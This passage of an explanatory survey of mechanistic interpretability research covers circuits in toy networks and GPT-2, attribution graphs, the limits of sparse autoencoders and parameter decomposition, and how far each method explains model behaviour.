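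More recent work has made such explanations more general. Clock additions and shuffles are examples of groups, which are systems of operations that can all be undone. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training leads each neuron to specialise in one of the group's basic matrix descriptions. The theorem applies to idealised networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair. Still, it covers infinitely many networks, so researchers don't always have to analyse each one from scratch.

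The explanation is less complete when an operation can't always be undone. On a ten-hour clock, for example, multiplying by 5 sends both 2 and 4 to 0. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to multiplication on clocks of certain sizes, where the account explains "a substantial fraction" of what the network represents and outputs.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

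The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research, has tried to explain far smaller networks than these. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in early 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

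ARC requires an explanation to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. One test is whether the estimate comes at least as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of compute. This is hard because sampling is so accurate. Running a network that is right 95% of the time on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

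ARC defines full understanding by a stricter test called surprise accounting. The researcher counts how much coincidence the explanation relies on, then adds whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is as surprising as a coin landing heads. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights.

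The ten-weight network passes. It compares two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC used 14 bits to check the signs of the ten weights and whether each of four of them was larger or smaller than 1. Four comparisons between quantities derived from the weights took another 4 bits. ARC used 22 more to check that two pairs of those quantities are equal to within one part in 2,048, because the network only works this well if they are. The total is 40 bits. ARC judges that training plausibly supplied about as many, but nobody measured that number.

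The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's estimate roughly matched sampling, and the researchers think they "more-or-less" fully understand it, though they are less sure than they were about the previous network.

ARC has not completely explained a network with 16 neurons and 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. If the list starts 3, 7, 5, the two neurons hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 7 and 0. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis, and the approximations get worse for the more complicated neurons.

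ARC has set a public challenge to match random sampling on this network, which it would consider a major breakthrough. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk on the same work, Hilton still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

### Why arithmetic may be a special case

Researchers can explain most of a network with 227,000 weights but not one with 432, partly because ARC's standard is stricter and partly because the tasks differ. On a clock with 113 hours, every number plays the same role, so a few formulas describe what happens to all of them. The network with 432 weights has no such symmetry, and it gets about one list in 20 wrong, so a complete explanation has to account for its mistakes as well as its method. ARC built a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy, but couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons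 to those of the handmade one, so knowing a good algorithm for a task isn't enough to explain a network that performs it.

Researchers chose modular addition and shuffles partly because mathematicians already understood them thoroughly. Stander and colleagues think that explanations of toy networks have succeeded largely because the networks learned circuits that reflect the task's true structure. They also studied only networks that had fully grokked, since those often have cleaner circuits. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to continue an arbitrary piece of text, so a researcher studying a language model would not know what to look for. Few networks trained on other kinds of tasks are candidates for full explanation, although Nick Cammarata calls a retrained version of InceptionV1 mostly understood. Some researchers train language models with sparse weights to make them easier to explain.

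The small networks are also little evidence of how the effort of explaining grows with size. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a model that solves its task with a single circuit, and they expected larger models to require automated methods. ARC explained its ten-weight network almost by brute force, checking each region of input where the network behaves linearly. The number of these regions grows exponentially with depth, so this approach was already impractical at 432 weights. A method that exploits structure might scale much better, but ARC has not found one that works on the 432-weight network. It expects that explaining a few hundred weights will have to become easy before anyone can fully explain a model with billions.

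## How much of a language model's behaviour do circuits explain?

GPT-2 small is a tiny language model by current standards, but it has over 100 million weights. That is too many to explain one by one, as ARC tried to do with its networks, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known case is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, all made from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name.

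The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A head selects which tokens to read from by computing a query from the current token's vector and a key from each token so far. It reads most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The heads pass the name along in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads do this by looking back at the first "John". Induction heads do it by a longer route, with help from previous-token heads.
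2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") read this information and alter the queries of the name-mover heads, which steers them away from "John". The information is mostly a pointer to the position of the first "John", and only partly the name itself.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", now read mainly from "Mary" and raise that name's score as the next token.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers take over if researchers switch off the ordinary name movers.

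To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences that mention three different names. They then compared the logits of "Mary" and "John", which are the scores these tokens get before the model converts scores into probabilities. In the full model, the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes that name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. In the circuit, the difference was 3.10, or 87% as large. The test left the MLPs in place, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do, although the model fails at the task without them.

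The backup heads show why this test isn't enough. When the researchers switched off all the ordinary name movers, the lead shrank by only 5%. And a smaller circuit, without backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, closer than the 26 heads did. So the researchers added a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two stayed similar when heads were removed at random or one class at a time, but a search for the most damaging combinations found some that left them up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the whole effect. The circuit must therefore lack parts that the model can use for this task.

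The explanation did predict a weakness. If the model avoids names that occur twice, mentioning Mary twice should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

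### Why the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the 87% test with small changes. They used the same measure:

*score = right name's lead in the circuit / right name's lead in the full model*

When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. The score fell when they took the replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token instead of treating each position separately. Some choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

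The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one sentence and by 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 on the same sentences in the circuit. The ratio of the average leads is 2 / 2.25, or 89%, while the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 138%. Miller and colleagues found scores as extreme as tens of thousands of percent on single sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

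These differences arise partly because the ablation method determines which task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Replacing activations with zeros destroys that shared information, so the circuit would also need the parts that work out that a name should come next. There is often no single correct ablation method. The 87% is a share of the average lead of one name over another, measured when the circuit is given everything else.

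Circuits for other behaviours can score even further from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examined circuits of SAE features for grammatically ambiguous sentences. One circuit in Pythia-70M scored 348%, and one in a Gemma model scored 7%. Scores approached 100% slowly and unevenly as the circuits included more features.

### Circuits often miss the model's mistakes

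All of these scores are for tasks that the model usually gets right. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce the model's errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of their 100,000 test sentences. They tested the handmade circuit and circuits from three automated methods, which had searched for connections that reproduce the model's full output, right or wrong. With averages as replacements, the circuits made the same choice as the model this often:

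| Circuit | Size | When the model is right | When the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task has only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. Over all sentences, the handmade circuit agrees with the model about 98.8% of the time. The rule "always choose the name that occurs once" describes no mechanism, but it would agree 99.1% of the time, because the model is right that often.

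Circuits reproduce a model's correct answers more often than its errors, and the rarity of errors explains only part of this gap. Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the hard science questions used to find one circuit, yet that circuit, with 1% of the model's connections, reproduced 80% of the right answers and only 54% of the wrong ones. Models also tend to choose wrong answers by a small margin, so a small disturbance can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers chosen by similar margins, several gaps on the science questions narrowed, and at least one disappeared. But on the names task, the handmade circuit still reproduced 95% of correct answers and 15% of errors.

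One exception was an automated circuit in a small model that completes documentation for Python code, which reproduced 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers. Other remedies involved trade-offs. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in an automated search on the names task, agreement on errors rose from 9% to 37%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 99% to 91%.

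The researchers had more success when they looked for what the handmade circuit lacked. Each of its 26 heads acts at one position in the sentence, and they added 63 more pairs of a head and a position. On new sentences, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind never raised the share of errors reproduced above 41%.

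Some of the restored heads carry information about the object that one person gives to the other. The model wrongly completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues took 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced and the smaller one did not, and replaced what these heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases. The change acted largely through the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the smaller circuit. The three-step explanation does not explain why the object matters.

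The model is right 99% of the time, and the original 26 heads reproduce nearly all of its behaviour in those cases. Reproducing three-quarters of the errors in the other 1% took more than twice as many additions, and the researchers only partly traced how those additions work. If other behaviours are similar, a high average score is a poor guide to how much remains to be explained. This is one circuit in one small model, so the ratio could be very different for other circuits or models.

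Correct answers are also weak evidence that a circuit captures the model's mechanism, because any competent method produces them. Reproducing the model's strange mistakes is stronger evidence, because different methods are less likely to share them. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could make the same mistakes for other reasons.

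### Attribution graphs

Finding a circuit of this kind requires a task with many similar prompts. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, and its parts are learned features instead of whole heads. Ameisen and colleagues make one as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate outputs and penalises having many active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
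2. They substitute these features for the MLP neurons to get a replacement model, like the 18-layer one that matched the original's next token on half of the less predictable prompts.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also copy the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each token) from the original model. The outputs now match exactly.
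4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions simply add up: *contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two*.
5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained. Then they group similar features by hand.

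The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that the explanation is right, because error nodes are added to make the match exact. These nodes affect later features, but nobody knows what they represent or what produced them.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. In one sample graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the prompt. By a more lenient measure, which scores each step separately, features and tokens accounted for 80%. The stricter figure is lower because an error node anywhere along a path excludes the whole path from the count.

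Pruning also shows that each added node improves the score less as the graph grows. For a prompt about a made-up organisation's acronym, a graph of 27 nodes scored 58% on the lenient measure, one of 55 nodes scored 70%, one of 137 scored 83%, and one of 236 scored 87%.

The researchers checked the graphs by ablating features in the original model. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs contain information about the mechanism. But when the researchers changed an activation in both the original model and the adjusted replacement model, the effects in the two models diverged more with each later layer.

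The broadest and most subjective coverage figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say even these successes reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In their study of poems, for example, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the cases. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the transcoder had missed the relevant features.

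A model's responses to unusual prompts can be especially hard to explain. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a single example, but safety researchers would most want to explain the model's response to inputs like this.

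A graph for one prompt may also not apply to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. They also tried to read the connections between features without reference to any prompt. This worked fairly well for addition, but elsewhere many of the strongest connections had no effect because they linked features that are never active together.

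### Why a head reads from one token and not another

The largest omission is attention. The graphs copy the attention patterns from the original model, so they show what information a head moved but not why it read from a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made the graphs "essentially useless". When they asked the model what year the Second World War ended and gave three options, it chose (B), 1945. The graph attributed the answer to the letter B in the question and left out how the model had picked the right option.

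Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to fill this gap. A head's attention score depends on a query and a key, and each of these comes from a vector that researchers can split into features. The score therefore splits into pairs:

*attention score = sum over all pairs of (activation of a feature at the reading token × activation of a feature at the token it reads × weight for that pair) + terms for biases and unexplained errors*

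In the question about the war, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. When the researchers suppressed this feature on 1945 and activated it on another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. But they couldn't fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

The method also showed, unexpectedly, that when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded if the colour and the fruit matched, and others if they didn't. The same heads seemed to distinguish right sums from wrong ones. The model did not seem to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with yellow.

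The extension has its own drawbacks. To identify which heads carried each connection, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs instead of transcoders, so the steps through the MLPs no longer add up as neatly. They also had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to test one mechanism, probably because other heads compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. And a head's attention to one token depends on its scores for all the others, so a full explanation must also cover why it attended so little to the rest of the text. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the cases where this matters. They gave no new estimate of the share of prompts they could explain, so it is unclear how much the method improves on the earlier estimate of a quarter.

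Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Their method looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys line up, and they have found some in large language models that people can interpret.

### Many circuits can fit the same behaviour

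A single behaviour can have many circuits, though researchers often speak of "the" circuit for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits in networks small enough to check every possibility. One of these networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits within it that each did the task perfectly on their own.

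Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. A network could do this task by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. Méloux and colleagues counted every assignment of such logical steps to neurons that was consistent with the activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

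The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But training a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, lowered the median. A somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are much larger and do far more tasks, so these results don't show how ambiguous their circuits are.

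Méloux and colleagues also discuss the reply that several valid explanations may coexist. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that another would work equally well.

This is a good reply when the explanations agree on every input that matters, as the two kinds of mechanics do. Circuits that agree on a test set might disagree on other inputs. The four circuits for the names task are nearly interchangeable when the model is right, but when it is wrong, one of them reproduces more than three times as many errors as two of the others. Non-uniqueness also makes it hard to measure coverage of parts. If 85 circuits fit equally well, a researcher who describes one of them can't say what share of the relevant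 parts it covers.

Stricter criteria would rule out some candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for all of a network's internal states and justify anything it leaves out. The indirect-object circuit fails a test of this kind because the model can use heads outside the circuit.

### One token at a time

These methods explain how a model chooses a single token. In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source tool for making attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) state that a behaviour must be expressible as one next-token prediction to be explained this way. Current models may write thousands of tokens while they reason or carry out a task. Explaining a 5,000-token answer would take 5,000 graphs, each often with hundreds of nodes even after pruning, and someone would still have to work out how the graphs fit together.

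Longer texts also make each graph harder to produce. The number of active features grows in proportion to input length, and the table of possible connections between them grows roughly with the square of that length. Hanna and colleagues therefore let users limit the number of features.

A graph for one token can still reveal something about a longer passage. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for that word that were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Changing those features changed the last word of the second line. But the researchers knew to choose that token because the lines rhymed. In a long chain of reasoning, it is often unclear which token was decisive.

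Small mismatches also accumulate over long outputs. Suppose a replacement model picked the same token as the original 99.9% of the time, far better than any result so far, and its mismatches were independent. It would reproduce a 1,000-token answer exactly only about 37% of the time. Many differences would be harmless changes of wording, but one wrong token in a calculation or a command could change everything that follows.

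## How much do learned feature dictionaries capture, and what do they miss?

An attribution graph can only include features that are in its dictionary, and error nodes account for everything else. A larger dictionary can capture more. In 2024 Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million entries, twice as many as OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4. The larger dictionaries contained rarer concepts, but part of what they missed did not seem to shrink as they grew.

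### From one million entries to 34 million

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Each SAE used fewer than 300 dictionary entries per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many entries had a clear meaning. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set this entry to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

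However, many entries in the larger dictionaries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Entries in the dictionary | Share inactive | Active entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many active ones. Better training can keep many more of the entries active. Gao and colleagues changed how they initialised and trained their SAEs, and only 7% of the entries in their largest one were inactive.

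Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts had their own dictionary entries. They gave the model a phrase such as "the physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each entry, and a person judged whether any was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas, but the researchers found entries in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

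They repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often its name appeared in text, and the threshold was similar in all four categories:

*frequency at which a concept has an even chance of its own entry ≈ 1 / (number of active entries)*

By this rule, a dictionary with 12 million active entries should include most concepts that occur at least once in 12 million tokens. Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion active entries.

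Training such a dictionary would take an enormous amount of compute. The amount needed to train an SAE grows with the number of entries multiplied by the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues expect the data to grow in proportion to the entries. Going from 12 million active entries to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for SAEs trained on GPT-4 grew more slowly, roughly as the number of entries to the power 0.65, which would reduce the increase to about 1,500 times. They add that this trend must eventually break down, because if it continued, each entry would have almost no examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would probably take much more compute than training the model itself.

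A dictionary may still represent something that has no entry of its own through a combination of other entries. An entry for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 60% is only the share of boroughs with their own entry, so the SAE's reconstruction may preserve more about London than that. But anyone searching the dictionary for a borough without its own entry would have to know which combination to look for.

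### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of many SAEs on one layer of GPT-4. In the formula, n is the number of entries and k is the number that can be active on each token:

*unexplained variance = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)*

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor. If k is 32, the formula simplifies to

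*unexplained variance ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20*

A dictionary with a million entries leaves about 36% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained share falls to 30% with 16 million entries and 25% with a billion, but never below 20%. Allowing 128 active entries per token instead of 32 lowers this floor only to about 18%.

The floor is an extrapolation, since even the largest SAEs were well above it. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be one, but the formula fitted much better when they included it. One explanation they suggest is that some of the activation is unstructured noise. In that case the floor might not matter much, because an explanation of the network could leave the noise out. Another is that the activations have structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture, which SAEs of this type would miss at any size.

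### What the remainder consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of activations that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to reconstruct. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion weights. For each token, they subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation to get an error vector, then measured how much of this vector a linear map of the original activation could predict. If the SAE has missed a feature that is a direction in the activation, a linear map should be able to recover it.

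The linear map typically predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The error's length was even easier to predict. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

As dictionaries grew, the linear part of the error shrank, as expected if it contained features that a larger dictionary can learn. The nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers when the number of active entries was held fixed, and fell slightly in other layers. If this continues, larger dictionaries will keep reducing the linear part but will barely reduce the nonlinear part.

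The nonlinear part seems to matter for the model's predictions, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the part's size. But the nonlinear part was harder to turn into features. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to describe.

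They also tried a slower, more thorough way of choosing which entries to use for each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Some of the nonlinear part may be distortion from the SAE itself, because the reconstruction alone predicted half of it. If so, a different kind of dictionary might avoid that distortion, even if a larger one doesn't.

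### Why more entries need not mean more concepts

The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many concepts a dictionary contains. In the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, a single entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. The narrower entries may be useful, but most of them subdivide something the smaller dictionary already had. The larger dictionaries also added new concepts, including a group of entries about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

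Feature absorption also makes entries less reliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example in which one entry stands for words that start with L and another for "lion". SAE training rewards using few entries, so the "lion" entry comes to include the information about the first letter as well, and the general entry stays inactive on "lion". Someone who relied on the general entry's description would be right about most words and wrong about a few, with no obvious way of knowing which. The problem is worse if two features always occur together, because no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

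A dictionary can also use many entries on a single feature, because some features are curved shapes, or manifolds, rather than single directions. The networks that do clock arithmetic, for example, store each number as a point on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that each entry became active on one arc. With more entries, the arcs became narrower and the SAE's training loss fell slightly, but all the entries, even 24 of them, still described the same circle.

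Training therefore involves a trade-off. An extra entry for a common circle reduces the error a little on many tokens, while an entry for a new, rare feature reduces it a lot on very few. Michaud and colleagues describe the trade-off with two exponents:

*frequency of the i-th most common feature ∝ i^(−(1 + α))*

*error on a feature that has n entries ∝ n^(−β)*

A high α means that features quickly become rare as one goes down the list. A low β means that a curved feature keeps benefiting from extra entries for a long time. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, it grows more slowly:

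*features found ∝ entries^((1 + β) / (1 + α))*

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as large finds only 25 times as many features. The number of features found per entry falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. A single common curved feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

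Michaud and colleagues don't know whether SAEs trained on real networks use many entries to cover a single curved feature piece by piece, because the features' true frequencies and shapes are unknown. On some hollow spheres, SAEs could use at least 10,000 entries. But real features also vary in strength, which puts the points at different distances from the centre. With this variation included, extra entries stopped helping after about two per dimension. The researchers think this is probably the strongest argument against the worry. They also looked at SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and did not find the many nearly identical entries that one would expect from piecewise covering.

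### Different runs give different dictionaries

If SAEs found the one correct list of features, two SAEs trained on the same layer should agree. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each entry in one SAE to an entry in the other, and counted a match as shared if the two entries read from similar directions and wrote to similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case).

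In Pythia 160M, a small model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. In Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 entries, they shared only 30%. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, although longer training increased it.

Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. If each of those eight had an independent 42% chance of containing a given entry, only about 1% of entries would be missing from all eight. Some entries seem to appear in nearly every training run, while many others depend on chance.

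Some of the entries without a match were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for picking out the right passages. The closest entry in the other SAE was for fragments of longer words. On average, though, shared entries were easier to describe.

The amount of disagreement depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of entries were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different training method. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this method gives more stable results. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. A researcher could describe 100% of the entries in one dictionary, but another training run would have produced a partly different list.

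### Google DeepMind's practical test

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this. They compared SAEs with linear probes trained directly on the activations at detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, including in kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful dictionary entries to handle these jailbreaks better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

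Classifiers built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than linear probes, which were nearly perfect even on new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single SAE entry couldn't even fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations. So the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct contained information that mattered for this task. The SAEs were still useful for quickly spotting irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data, such as whether they ended in a bracket.

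The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had also reported disappointing results. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data. The two projects shared researchers, so this evidence was not fully independent. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warned that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful.

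The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the jailbreak test revealed little about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that cope better with new data, because that depends on whether classifiers based on a few concepts generalise well. He added that when a simple method does as well as an SAE, the task may not have needed interpretability. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts, and that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them.

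Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the human one. An SAE could find the model's concept and still perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. A fairer test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

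Marks thinks that rough, partial interpretability may be almost as valuable as a complete version, and he had always used SAEs as a kind of clustering tool. But he conceded that the many people who had hoped SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate list of a model's features probably had to change their minds.

### Taking the weights apart

Researchers still use SAEs in 2026, sometimes as components of other methods. One of the main alternatives is parameter decomposition, which splits the model's weights into parts instead of fitting a new network to its activations. The parts must add up to the original weights, so in principle they leave out nothing in the weights, although researchers still have to find out what each part does.

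Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a first version of parameter decomposition in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes that version as impractical because it took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. The replacement it introduced worked on slightly larger models, but these were still mostly toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, and decomposed all of it except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

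VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*weight matrix = sum of (direction a piece writes to × direction it reads from) + leftover*

Each piece measures how far the input lies along one direction and adds that amount of another direction to the output. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. Training adjusts the pieces so that few are important at a time and the leftover is small. It also requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is fully or partly switched off. To enforce this, an algorithm searches for the combinations that change the output most.

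This requirement is stricter than one that only tests switching off all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. The requirement also discourages splitting one piece into many narrow copies during training, because partly switching on the copies that were supposed to be unimportant would make the output too large.

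The result had about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 were important for an average token. How much of the model's performance they preserved depended on what the researchers left switched on:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
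| Important pieces only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The 82% shows that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights, but not that they explain them. The last row comes closer to measuring how much of the computation is covered, and its value is similar to the 10% that OpenAI's SAE reached on GPT-4. The two results are hard to rank because the SAE replaced a single layer of a much larger model, while VPD decomposed every layer of a tiny one.

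VPD also failed its strictest test, which searched for damaging combinations of pieces labelled unimportant. The model's text was still partly coherent after 20 search steps, but after 160 its predictions barely resembled the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but the failure means that pieces labelled unimportant can matter a great deal in combination.

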